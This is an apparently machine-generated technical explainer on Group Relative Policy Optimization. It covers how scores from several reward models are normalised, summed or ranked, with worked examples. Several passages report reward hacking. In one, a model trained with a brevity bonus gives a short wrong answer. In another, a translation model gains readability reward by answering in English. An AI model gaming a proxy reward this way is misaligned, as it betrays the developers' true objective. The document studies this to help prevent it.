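# Combining several reward models by rank in GRPO, and the risks of weighted proxy rewards

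## What is GRPO, and where do several reward signals enter it?

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method for training language models. The training program samples several responses to a prompt from the model and scores them. It then adjusts the model to make responses with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. Developers often score responses for several qualities, such as correctness, safety and readability, and have to combine those scores before updating the model. One way is to rank the responses by each score and take a weighted sum of the ranks.

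A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Reinforcement learning makes some responses more likely and others less likely, and researchers call the model being trained the policy. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to decide which responses should become more likely. Developers collect people's comparisons of pairs of responses and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which scores any response. Then they train the policy to produce responses that score well. For mathematics and code, they can often do without a reward model, because a simple program can compare the final answer with the known one or run the tests.

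Each training update computes the change to the model's parameters that would make a response more likely, then multiplies that change by a coefficient, which in GRPO is the advantage. A positive advantage makes the response more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and a larger magnitude gives a stronger effect. An update can't make the same response both more and less likely, so a list of five scores, whatever their source, must be combined into a single advantage.

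### One training step

Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper about a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The standard method until then, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict what score to expect, and compares each response with the prediction. GRPO does away with the extra network and compares the responses with each other. A step runs like this:

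1. Sample a group of G responses to one prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64. The default is 8 in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation of an open-source implementation.
2. Score each response, which gives the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$.
3. Subtract the group's mean from each reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the advantage.
4. Raise the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lower that of responses with a negative one. Every token (word or piece of a word) in a response gets the same advantage.

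Step 3 as a formula, with $\mu$ for the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ for their standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, define the standard deviation as the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, and set every advantage to zero when all the rewards in a group are equal. Such a group therefore affects the policy only through any penalty terms.

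Suppose a reward model gives eight responses the scores 2, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 7 and 9. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 2.

| Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | −3 | −1.5 |
| 4 (three responses) | −1 | −0.5 |
| 5 (two responses) | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | +2 | +1 |
| 9 | +4 | +2 |

The response with a 9 gets the strongest push upwards. The two with a 5 get no push, even if both are good answers. Multiplying all eight scores by ten and adding a hundred leaves the last column unchanged, because the subtraction cancels any added constant and the division cancels any common factor. Vojnovic and Yun point out that in a group of two, the better response always gets +1 and the worse −1, whatever the gap between their scores.

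*DeepSeekMath* presents GRPO's group-relative advantages as a good fit for reward models, which learn from comparisons between responses to the same question. However, the best response in a bad group also gets a positive advantage. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than they use for PPO, because a response's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group.

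### GRPO without the standard deviation

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, object to the division in step 3. The standard deviation differs from prompt to prompt, so dividing by it gives some prompts more weight than others. With a pass/fail reward of 1 or 0 and a group of eight responses, if four pass, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the division doubles every distance from the mean. If seven pass, it is 0.33 and the division triples them. Very easy and very hard prompts gain influence relative to prompts where half the responses pass, which they call difficulty bias.

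*What Broke & Why* (2026) makes the stronger claim that advantages are larger on nearly decided prompts than on contested ones. That is true of the one wrong answer in the 7–1 group, whose advantage is −2.65, compared with ±1 in the even group. It isn't true of the 7–1 group on average, because the seven right answers get only 0.38 each, which brings the average magnitude down to 0.66.

The remedy is a variant that Liu, Chen and colleagues named Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". It subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its advantages for the example above are in the middle column of the table. It also removes GRPO's division by response length, which made the penalty per token smaller for longer wrong answers. When they trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition mathematics, response length grew less with Dr. GRPO than with GRPO, and wrong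 answers were much shorter.

Evidence that Dr. GRPO improves accuracy is weaker. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared it with standard GRPO on grade-school mathematics, training a model of about a billion parameters for only 80 steps. Dr. GRPO reached accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 in two runs, against 0.526 in a single standard run, so the gain is about as large as the difference between the two Dr. GRPO runs.

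Hugging Face warns that without the division, the size of the updates depends directly on the raw scale of the reward. This matters when several scores are used, because a reward model whose scores spread ten times as widely produces advantages ten times as large.

### Clipping, the KL penalty and reward hacking

GRPO also limits how far the policy can move. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set fraction within an update (20% by default in Hugging Face's implementation). The KL penalty grows with the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained policy has moved from a reference policy, usually its starting point.

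*DeepSeekMath* gave the KL penalty a weight of 0.04, while Hugging Face's default is zero. The change reflects a different kind of reward. Liu, Chen and colleagues explain that a reward model is accurate only for responses roughly like those it learned from, which the starting policy wrote, so the penalty keeps the policy close enough to its starting point for the scores to stay accurate. A program that checks a final answer against the known one doesn't have this weakness, so developers of reasoning models often leave the penalty out. Anyone who uses a learned reward model with the default weight of zero is training without this safeguard.

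A reward model's score is a measurable proxy for what the developers want, which is called the true objective. They can't compute this objective during training, so experimenters approximate it afterwards with a separate judge, a verifier or human ratings. Reward hacking means that the policy gains proxy reward in a way that does worse on the true objective. A formal definition compares how the two rewards rank a pair of policies. Overoptimisation means that, over a training run, the proxy keeps rising while the true objective falls, often after both improved at first.

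In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, for example, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) asked a small Qwen model for the remainder when 46 to the power of 925 is divided by 21. After training on correctness alone, the model worked through the problem in 205 tokens and correctly answered 4. After training on correctness plus a bonus for staying under 200 tokens, it answered "1" in 8 tokens. Each score was accurate, since the answer was short and the correctness check gave it no credit, so the proxy that failed was the sum of the two scores.

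Proxies can also become outdated as the policy changes. *DeepSeekMath* suggests that an old reward model might not be good enough to supervise the current policy, and experiments with retraining it on the policy's newer responses, mixed with 10% of historical data.

### Why developers use several signals

Li and colleagues write that "no single signal captures everything one wants." A program that checks correctness doesn't measure tone or length. Unit tests check whether code works but don't measure its speed, so developers add a reward for speed. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists efficiency, safety, coherence and gender bias among the things developers now try to cover with separate rewards. A reward signal here can be a reward model, a language model acting as judge, a classifier or a fixed rule.

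Developers also combine reward models to reduce errors in measuring a single quality, though the arithmetic looks the same. For example, they might train an ensemble of four reward models on the same kind of human comparisons, all to measure helpfulness. If three give a response a high score and one a low score, at least one is probably wrong, and developers average the scores to try to cancel the error. Averaging can only cancel errors that differ between models, so if all four overrate a response, the average does too. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which such shared errors left ensembles open to some reward hacking.

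A helpfulness score and a safety score can disagree without either being wrong. Clear instructions for making a poison, for example, may be both very helpful and very unsafe. Averaging the scores sets how much helpfulness the developers will give up for how much safety, but it doesn't make either score more accurate. The weights in this kind of mixture reflect the developers' priorities, whereas those in an ensemble reflect how far they trust one measurement over another. Many real mixtures combine both kinds of weighting, for instance by using two helpfulness models and one safety classifier, so their weights reflect both priorities and trust.

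### Where the signals meet

Liu, Dong and colleagues say the common practice is to combine the signals before group normalisation. The training program multiplies each raw score by its weight, adds up the results, and runs step 3 once on the totals. Hugging Face's implementation does this by default, and each weight is 1 unless the developer changes it.

The alternative is to run step 3 separately for each signal, then take a weighted sum of the results. GDPO, a method from Liu, Dong and colleagues, does this and also normalises across the whole batch of prompts so that the advantages don't grow as developers add signals. Hugging Face offers the same order of operations as an option. Rank normalisation also handles each signal separately, replacing each score with its rank in the group before the weighted sum.

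The order changes what the policy learns. Take two responses and two pass/fail signals with equal weights. If one response fails both checks and the other passes one, the totals are 0 and 1; if the other passes both, they are 0 and 2. Summing first gives advantages of −1 and +1 in either case, since a group of two always does. Normalising first gives −1 and +1 in the former case but −2 and +2 in the latter, so passing both checks earns twice the push. (Liu, Dong and colleagues report 0.71 and 1.41 instead of 1 and 2, because they use the version of the standard deviation that divides by G − 1.)

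A lay summary of *GDPO* describes a more worrying collision, in which an accurate but verbose answer and a brief but wrong one end up with identical scores. Four responses are enough to show it:

| Response | Correct | Short | Advantage, summing first | Advantage, normalising first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| B | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| C | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
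| D | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

Summing the rewards before normalising gives the only correct answer the same advantage as two wrong ones. Normalising each reward first gives it a larger advantage, but only because correct answers are rarer than short ones in this group. If D had also been short, the two signals would have been exact opposites, and with equal weights they would have cancelled to zero in either order. Liu, Dong and colleagues overlook this when they present three responses with rewards (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) as a case their method fixes. Each signal's advantages are non-zero there, but the two signals cancel for every response.

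Developers can also keep the signals separate throughout training by training one policy per signal and then taking a weighted average of the finished models' parameters. Li and colleagues credit this approach to 2023 work by Ramé and colleagues. It requires a training run for every signal, but developers can try new averaging weights later without retraining. GRPO needs no change, since each run uses only one score.

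## Why can scores from different reward models not simply be added?

The usual way of training reward models doesn't ensure that a point from one model is worth the same as a point from another, but adding raw scores treats them as equal.

### The Bradley-Terry model

When a reward model learns from people's comparisons, training adjusts it until the gap between its scores for two responses predicts which one they chose. The usual formula for this is the Bradley-Terry model. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* sets out, it gives each response a positive strength $p$, and response A beats response B with probability $p_A / (p_A + p_B)$. Writing each strength as $e^r$ replaces it with a score $r$ that can take any value:

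$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance that people prefer A, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. The training loss for a comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the response people chose. With a gap of 2, the loss is 0.13 if people chose the higher-scoring response and 2.13 if they chose the other.

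The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so scores of 3 and 1 produce the same loss as 103 and 101. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that the constant added to the scores can differ from prompt to prompt, because people compare only responses to the same prompt. A reward model could score every answer to a cooking question around 50 and every answer to a tax question around −20 and still fit the comparisons perfectly. A score of 7 therefore has no meaning on its own. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns against reading a score as the probability that a response is correct.

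The constant does little harm in GRPO because it is the same for every response in a group, so subtracting the group mean removes it, even from a sum of several models' scores. But it matters for rules that compare levels between models, such as taking the lowest or the median score, since a model with a low constant would supply the minimum every time. Eisenstein and colleagues fix this by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. The penalty is unnecessary for reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as "toxic" or "not toxic".

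### Why gaps aren't comparable either

Once the constants cancel, only the gaps between scores remain, and the Bradley-Terry model gives these a definite size. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley-Terry from a more general model that divides the gap by a scale, which Bradley-Terry sets to 1. Doubling every score would therefore change the predictions, turning an 88% preference into a 98% one. If two reward models were both perfectly calibrated, so that responses they favoured at 88% won 88% of the time, their gaps would be in the same unit.

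That unit measures how reliably people prefer one response to another, not how much better it is. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal et al., 2024) gives the example of two responses that beat a reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. If the reference is already good, people would hardly notice the difference between the two. But their scores differ by 2.3, as much as the scores of a response that ties with the reference and one that beats it 91% of the time.

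When scores are added, a very high score on one quality can offset a poor one on another. In one example, a response beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while a second response does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Even with perfectly calibrated reward models, the raw scores of the two responses add up to the same total, so the sum doesn't favour the response that does well on both.

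Real reward models are not perfectly calibrated, partly because there is little data on each response. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts reward models with chess ratings, where a small number of players play many games each. Preference data has about as many responses as comparisons, so most responses appear in very few comparisons. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) argues that a reward model is therefore more reliable about which of two responses is better than about how much better it is. The paper infers this mainly from the training method and doesn't measure it directly.

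There is more direct evidence that gaps differ between models. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) trained ten reward models under identical conditions to score responses from 1 to 20. Their scores for the same preferred response typically had a standard deviation of about 2. Different constants could explain some of that spread, but not why the gap between the preferred and the rejected response also varied from model to model. The disagreement was much smaller on reasoning prompts. In a similar experiment in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), the ten models shared most of their parameters, and the gaps still differed.

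Scores differ more obviously between models from different developers. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared reward models on one-word answers to the same question and found large differences in the scale and range of their scores. The benchmark *RewardBench* (2024) recorded large negative scores from models trained with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), because these models sum log-probabilities over a whole response. Other models don't use Bradley-Terry. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained one on users' reactions to chatbot answers, with scores from 1 to 4. To interpret gaps between its scores as confidence, they first had to fit a conversion formula on half of their test data.

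### The signal with the largest spread dominates

GRPO standardises the total after adding, which fixes the spread of the total but leaves each signal's share of it as it was. Suppose a developer cares mostly about safety and gives it a weight of 0.8, against 0.2 for helpfulness. The safety classifier gives scores between 0 and 1, while the helpfulness model's scores run from 2 to 8:

| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Weighted sum | Advantage |
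| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 2 | 1.12 | −1.4 |
| B | 0.7 | 4 | 1.36 | −0.2 |
| C | 0.3 | 6 | 1.44 | +0.2 |
| D | 0.1 | 8 | 1.68 | +1.4 |

The responses rank exactly in order of helpfulness, and training pushes hardest towards the least safe one. A would outrank D only if safety had more than 7.5 times the weight of helpfulness.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove the general version. If the signals are uncorrelated and the group is very large, the correlation between a signal and the advantage is

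$$\text{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the signal and $\sigma$ that of the total. With two signals whose standard deviations are 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. A weight simply multiplies the standard deviation, so the narrower signal needs five times the weight of the other to have equal influence. When signals are correlated, the formula gains a term for their covariance, and a narrow signal that conflicts with a wide one can end up negatively correlated with the advantage, as safety does in the table.

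When scores are added, each reward model's influence depends on the spread of its scores within the group. A safety classifier may separate harmful from harmless prompts very well and still give all eight responses to a request for a soup recipe a score of 0.99, in which case it has no effect on that group. These spreads differ between prompts and change during training, so one fixed set of weights can't correct for them. Dropping the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, doesn't help, because the scores still enter the sum at their original scales.

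A large spread can also be mostly noise. Ichihara and colleagues simulated a choice among 50 actions with three reward signals, each giving an action's true value plus random noise with a standard deviation of 10, 1 or 0.1. They also made the second signal conflict slightly with the first. The true values had a standard deviation of 1, so noise made up about 99% of the first signal's variance. GRPO improved the two more precise signals slowly or not at all.

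They then trained three small language models to translate English into readable Japanese, with one score for accuracy and one for readability. Readability went up and accuracy went down in all three. One of them, a Llama model, learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. In one example it scored 0.99 for readability by answering in English. A separate judge, GPT-4o mini, preferred its translations to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time. But it preferred the trained version 53% of the time for a Qwen model and 66% for Sarashina, a Japanese model, so letting readability dominate didn't always make the translations worse overall.

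### An ablation with two signals

Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, tested the order of operations while keeping everything else the same. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on mathematics problems without showing it the correct answers, sampling seven responses per problem. They used two signals:

- Cluster voting rewards a response according to the share of the group's readable answers that match its own, so it lies between 0 and 1. They added a small bonus for correct formatting.
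- Self-certainty measures how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities are, averaged over the response. Its scale depends on the size of the vocabulary.

Both had a weight of 0.5. One version standardised each signal within the group and then added them; the other added the raw signals and standardised the total. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, was as follows:

| | Best accuracy | Accuracy at step 280 |
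| --- | --- | --- |
| Standardise, then add | 73.0% | 67.2% |
| Add, then standardise | 69.4% | 46.5% |

Both versions produce advantages with a standard deviation of about 1, so the difference can't come from larger updates. To find the cause, they split the training loss into one part per signal and measured each part's gradient with respect to the token log-probabilities. When they added the signals before standardising them, the gradient from self-certainty was 10 to 20 times as large as that from cluster voting throughout training, despite the equal weights. When they standardised first, the two gradients were similar in size.

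The model seems to have needed both signals, so letting cluster voting dominate instead of self-certainty would probably not have been enough. In separate runs with only one signal, accuracy on GSM8K eventually fell to zero whichever signal was used, though these runs also lacked an extra penalty used in the ablation. The ablation covers one small model, and Joarder and colleagues give no range across random seeds. The 21-point difference at step 280 is probably too large to be chance, but I would put less weight on the 3.6-point difference at the peak.

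### Reward gain

The standard deviation of a signal doesn't distinguish useful differences from noise. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, isolate the useful part. They study rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge model checks one at a time. The judge's score for a criterion is the log-probability it gives to "Yes" minus the log-probability it gives to "No". The reward gain of criterion $k$ is the average score of responses that really meet it minus the average score of those that don't:

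$$\Delta_k = \bar{D}_k^{\text{met}} - \bar{D}_k^{\text{not met}}$$

Here $D_k$ is the judge's score, and a bar marks an average. Meeting a criterion with weight $w_k$ raises the total by $w_k \Delta_k$ on average, so equal weights give equal influence only if the gains $\Delta_k$ are equal.

Using Mistral-7B as the judge on PointRubric, a dataset with a true label for every criterion, they found an average gain of 22.0 with a variance of 86.2, a standard deviation of about 9. Turning the scores into yes/no verdicts made the gains slightly more uneven relative to their average, which was 0.71 with a standard deviation of about 0.37.

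Suppose three criteria have gains of 30, 10 and 10 points. A response that meets only the first gets 30 points and one that meets the other two gets 20, so the worse response scores higher. Fan and colleagues found that Mistral-7B's summed scores ranked pairs correctly 99.0% of the time when the response that met more criteria also had the advantage in gains, and 86.4% of the time when the other response had that advantage.

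The obvious remedy is to rescale each criterion so that its gain is 1. They did this using the true labels, which developers wouldn't normally have, and measured how often the totals put a whole group of responses in the right order:

| Judge and dataset | Raw scores | Raw, equal gains | Probabilities | Probabilities, equal gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 75.30% | 70.26% | 74.58% | 71.70% |
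| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 14.87% | 12.39% | 13.45% | 12.57% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 84.89% | 79.14% | 85.13% | 82.49% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 36.99% | 21.95% | 36.11% | 30.62% |

Dividing each criterion's scores by its gain, so that all gains were equal, made the ranking worse every time. Fan and colleagues explain that the judge can barely assess a criterion with a small gain, and dividing by a small number magnifies the judge's errors along with the signal.

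However, the drop for raw scores is probably exaggerated. When all the responses in a group met a criterion, or none did, there was no gain to divide that criterion's scores by, so they were left unscaled. This happened for at least one criterion in 444 of the 565 RubricHub-6 groups. Differences of several points on such a criterion are pure error, but they can outweigh the other criteria, each now worth one point when met. Probabilities avoid most of this mismatch because they already lie between 0 and 1, and their drop is smaller, at 0.9 to 5.5 percentage points.

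Weights that reflect importance don't reliably help either. PointRubric gives hard criteria a weight of 3 and soft ones a weight of 1. Fan and colleagues compared these official weights with equal ones across two judges and five ways of combining scores. The official weights improved the ranking in four of the ten cases, worsened it in four and made no difference in two, even though the correct ranking was calculated with the official weights.

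## How are scores turned into ranks within a group and combined?

A gap of one point can mean different things under two reward models, but third place out of eight is third place under both. For rank normalisation, the training program handles each prompt's group separately:

1. Rank the G responses by the first signal's scores, giving 1 to the worst and G to the best.
2. If several responses have the same score, give each of them the average of the ranks they take up. Two responses that share ranks 2 and 3 both get 2.5.
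3. Rescale the ranks so that they run from −1 to 1.
4. Do the same for every other signal.
5. For each response, multiply each rescaled rank by the weight of its signal and add up the results.
6. Use the sum as the reward in GRPO, which standardises it within the group.

With $\rho_{ik}$ for the rank of response $i$ under signal $k$, and $w_k$ for the signal's weight, steps 3 and 5 are

$$u_{ik} = \frac{2\rho_{ik} - G - 1}{G - 1}, \qquad R_i = \sum_k w_k\, u_{ik}$$

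In a group of eight without ties, the rescaled ranks are −1, −0.71, −0.43, −0.14, 0.14, 0.43, 0.71 and 1. A response's rescaled rank is the share of the other responses that score lower minus the share that score higher. A response that scores higher than six of the other seven and lower than one gets (6 − 1)/7, or 0.71.

Each signal's rescaled ranks average to zero within the group, so their weighted sum does too. GRPO's subtraction of the mean therefore changes nothing, and only the division by the standard deviation has an effect. Each signal's scores have to be ranked before they are combined, because otherwise the signal with the largest spread would determine most of the order.

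### An example with four responses

Suppose reward models A and B score four responses, and the developer gives them equal weights of 0.5:

| Response | Score from A | Score from B | Raw sum | Rescaled rank, A | Rescaled rank, B | Rank average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 9.0 | 0.20 | 9.2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| b | 2.0 | 0.80 | 2.8 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.67 |
| c | 1.5 | 0.70 | 2.2 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
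| d | 1.0 | 0.30 | 1.3 | −1 | −0.33 | −0.67 |

The raw sums rank the responses a, b, c, d, which is the same order A gives, because A's scores span 8 points and B's span only 0.6. The rank averages put b first and d last, with a and c tied in between.

The advantages differ even more than the orders. Response b comes second under A and first under B, but with raw sums GRPO gives it an advantage of −0.34, because the 9.0 for response a raises the group's mean above b's sum, so training would make b less likely. With ranks, b gets +1.41, d gets −1.41, and the other two get 0.

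Multiplying all of B's scores by 100 changes the raw sums to 29, 82, 71.5 and 31, which puts b first and a last, but it doesn't change the rank averages. Neither does any other strictly increasing transformation $f$ of either model's scores, such as taking logarithms of positive scores or turning log-odds into probabilities. Because $f(x)$ is greater than $f(y)$ exactly when $x$ is greater than $y$, every response still beats the same responses. The transformation can also vary from prompt to prompt, so the arbitrary constants that Bradley-Terry training allows don't affect the ranks.

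The drawback of using ranks is that the step from 9.0 to 2.0 counts no more than the step from 2.0 to 1.5. *Inference-Time Scaling for Joint Audio-Video Generation* (2026) describes the same trade-off outside training, where developers pick the best of several generated clips by adding percentile ranks, which avoids the mismatch of scales but discards the magnitudes.

Dividing by the standard deviation at the end also hides how much the signals agree. If B had ordered the responses c, d, b, a, nearly the reverse of A's order, the rank averages would be 0, 0, 0.33 and −0.33, half as large as before. But after the division, the best response would still get +1.41 and the worst −1.41.

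### Ties

Rounding can make different scores equal, so it is not a strictly increasing transformation. If A rounded its scores to whole numbers, b and c would both score 2 and share a rescaled rank of 0. The averages would become 0, 0.5, 0.17 and −0.67, and c would move ahead of a.

Ties are rare among reward-model scores with many decimal places but common among marks on a short scale. In *IRPM* (2026), a judge model that scores each response on its own gave both responses in a pair the same score 8.2% of the time on average. Averaging eight sampled scores for each response reduced this to 0.47%. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) examined groups of eight responses, each given points for meeting criteria, and found ties in 5.8% of pairs on medical data and 20.6% on science data.

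Pass/fail checks produce the most ties. In *From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026), the share of prompts with both right and wrong answers in their group fell below 40% late in training, so in most groups every response tied.

A program that sorts the scores and numbers them from 1 to G breaks ties by position in the list. The safety classifier gave all eight responses to a soup recipe request the same score, but numbering them by position would spread them from −1 to 1, as if they differed in safety. Position is unrelated to quality, so the effects cancel out over many steps, but they add noise to every update at the classifier's full weight. If a helpfulness model had the same weight, about half the variance of the total would be noise.

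With average ranks, all eight responses get 4.5, which rescales to 0, so the classifier contributes nothing to that group. The other signals then determine the advantages alone, however small their weights. For example, a mixture might put a weight of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on brevity. If all eight answers in a group are wrong and have different lengths, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation cancels the 0.1 weight. The shortest answer then gets an advantage of +1.53, the same as if brevity were the only signal.

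In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) keep ties because arbitrary tie-breaking would add noise. They train a model to answer questions about images and use a judge to reward sound reasoning as well as correct answers. The judge reads the responses in a group that have the correct final answer and sorts them into tiers. Each response gets one point for every response in a lower tier and half a point for every other response in its own tier. Jia and colleagues divide each response's points by the number of other correct responses and subtract the average result, which is always one half.

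With five correct responses in tiers of one, three and one, the top response gets 0.5, the three in the middle get 0 and the bottom one gets −0.5. These values are half the rescaled ranks from the formula above. Jia and colleagues add them to a reward of 1 for a correct answer, so however the judge ranks the correct responses, they get between 0.5 and 1.5, which is always more than the 0 that wrong ones get.

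Developers can avoid some ties by ranking a judge's underlying score instead of its verdict. When Fan and colleagues added up Mistral-7B's yes/no verdicts on PointRubric instead of its raw scores, the share of groups in the right order fell from 75.3% to 31.4%. Ties probably account for much of the difference, because a tied pair counts as an error whenever one response really met more criteria. Probabilities can also produce ties, because a confident judge's probabilities are close to 0 or 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, log-odds of 20 and 30 both become a probability of exactly 1, so ranking the log-odds is safer.

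### Pass/fail signals

For a pass/fail signal, averaging the ranks of ties gives a simple result. Let $p$ responses pass and $f$ fail, with $p + f = G$. The failures take up ranks 1 to $f$, and the passes take up ranks $f + 1$ to $G$. The two average ranks are

$$\bar\rho_{\text{fail}} = \frac{f + 1}{2}, \qquad \bar\rho_{\text{pass}} = \frac{f + 1 + G}{2}$$

and the gap between them is $G/2$, no matter how many responses pass. After rescaling, a pass gets $f/(G-1)$ and a failure gets $-p/(G-1)$.

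Subtracting the group mean from the raw scores of 1 and 0 gives almost the same numbers. The mean is $p/G$, so a pass gets $f/G$ and a failure gets $-p/G$. Ranking a pass/fail signal is therefore the same as centring it and multiplying by $G/(G-1)$, which is 1.14 for a group of eight:

| Passes out of 8 | Average ranks (pass, fail) | Rescaled ranks (pass, fail) | Centred raw scores (pass, fail) |
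| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8, 4 | 1, −0.14 | 0.875, −0.125 |
| 4 | 6.5, 2.5 | 0.57, −0.57 | 0.5, −0.5 |
| 7 | 5, 1 | 0.14, −1 | 0.125, −0.875 |

If the pass/fail signal is the only one, ranking changes nothing, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the constant. In a mixture, ranking the signal is like subtracting its mean without dividing by its standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO. In a group of eight, the rescaled ranks of a signal without ties have a standard deviation of 0.65, compared with 0.57 for a pass/fail signal when four responses pass and 0.38 when one or seven do. Ranking therefore equalises the spread of different signals only when they have similar patterns of ties.

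The identity depends on giving tied answers the average of their ranks. If the program broke ties by position, four correct answers would get ranks 5 to 8, which rescale to 0.14, 0.43, 0.71 and 1. One correct answer would then get seven times the reward of another just because of its position.

### GOPO and other rank formulas

Group Ordinal Policy Optimization (GOPO), the method from Choi and colleagues, applies ranking to a single reward model. It gives rank 1 to the best response, and the advantage is

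$$A_i = 2 - (\rho_i - 1)\,\frac{4}{G - 1}$$

Each response gets twice its rescaled rank, so the best gets 2, the worst gets −2 and the others are evenly spaced between them. Choi and colleagues chose these limits to match two standard deviations of a standardised score. They give no rule for ties, and the formula assumes that no two responses have the same score.

GOPO uses these values directly as advantages, without standardising them. Their average square is $4(G+1)/(3(G-1))$, or 1.71 in a group of eight, whereas GRPO's advantages have an average square of 1. If GRPO standardised the same ranks, the best of eight would get 1.53 instead of 2, so GOPO's advantages are 31% larger. Choi and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, this makes the gradients larger, and they link it to a faster rise in KL divergence. Any comparison between GOPO and standard GRPO therefore tests both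 the ranking and the larger advantages.

Niu and colleagues use a version that runs from 0 to 1 for tasks without a checkable answer, such as creative writing. Other methods rank responses without scoring them. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use a generative reward model, which reads two responses and writes out which is better. They compare the responses in a group with each other and reward each one by how many comparisons it wins. If the verdicts are consistent, the number of wins is the rank minus 1.

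The judge's verdicts may be inconsistent. Suppose it compares each pair of three responses five times, and prefers a to b by 5–0, b to c by 4–1 and c to a by 3–2. Each response wins one comparison, so counting wins would tie all three. Wang and colleagues resolve such cycles with a method based on the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. Here that ranking is a, b, c, despite the narrow 3–2 preference for c over a.

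Comparing every pair takes many calls to the judge. Eight responses make 28 pairs, or 140 calls at five votes per pair. As an alternative that needs fewer calls, Wang and colleagues compare each response with a few reference responses. They also argue that win counts reflect how much better one response is than another, but this is only loosely true, because neighbours in a consistent ranking always differ by exactly one win, whether the judge found them nearly equal or far apart.

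Without ties, all these formulas contain the same information, where $u$ is the rescaled rank:

| Method | Reward for the best | Reward for the worst | In terms of $u$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rank normalisation | 1 | −1 | $u$ |
| GOPO | 2 | −2 | $2u$ |
| Niu and colleagues | 1 | 0 | $(u + 1)/2$ |
| Jia and colleagues | 0.5 | −0.5 | $u/2$ |
| Wang and colleagues | $G - 1$ wins | 0 wins | $(G - 1)(u + 1)/2$ |

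GRPO would produce the same advantages from any of them if it standardised that one with no other reward added. The constants matter when a developer adds the ranks to another reward or skips the standardisation as GOPO does.

### Combining signals by priority

Ranks can also be combined without adding them. RLVR², a method from Fan and colleagues, also keeps only the order under each criterion but combines the orders through Bradley-Terry scores. Niu and colleagues sort by one signal at a time. They place correct answers before wrong ones, divide the correct answers into bins by length, with shorter bins first, and use the reward model's order only within a bin. With bins 500 tokens wide, a correct answer of 400 tokens would rank above one of 900 regardless of their reward model scores, but those scores would determine the order of correct answers of 400 and 450 tokens.

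This needs no weights, but a longer answer in a later bin always ranks lower, however much better it is.

When a program can check the answers, Niu and colleagues turn the final rank into a limited bonus on top of the pass/fail score $s_i$, with rank 1 as the best:

$$R_i = s_i + \tau \tanh\!\left(\frac{G}{\rho_i} - 1\right)$$

The tanh function levels off at 1, so $\tau$ is the largest possible bonus. In a group of eight, the curve barely separates the top two responses, although Niu and colleagues present it as a strong incentive for top-ranked responses. First and second place get bonuses of $1.00\tau$ and $0.995\tau$, while fourth and fifth get $0.76\tau$ and $0.54\tau$. Moving up a place in the middle of the group therefore raises the bonus much more than moving from second to first.

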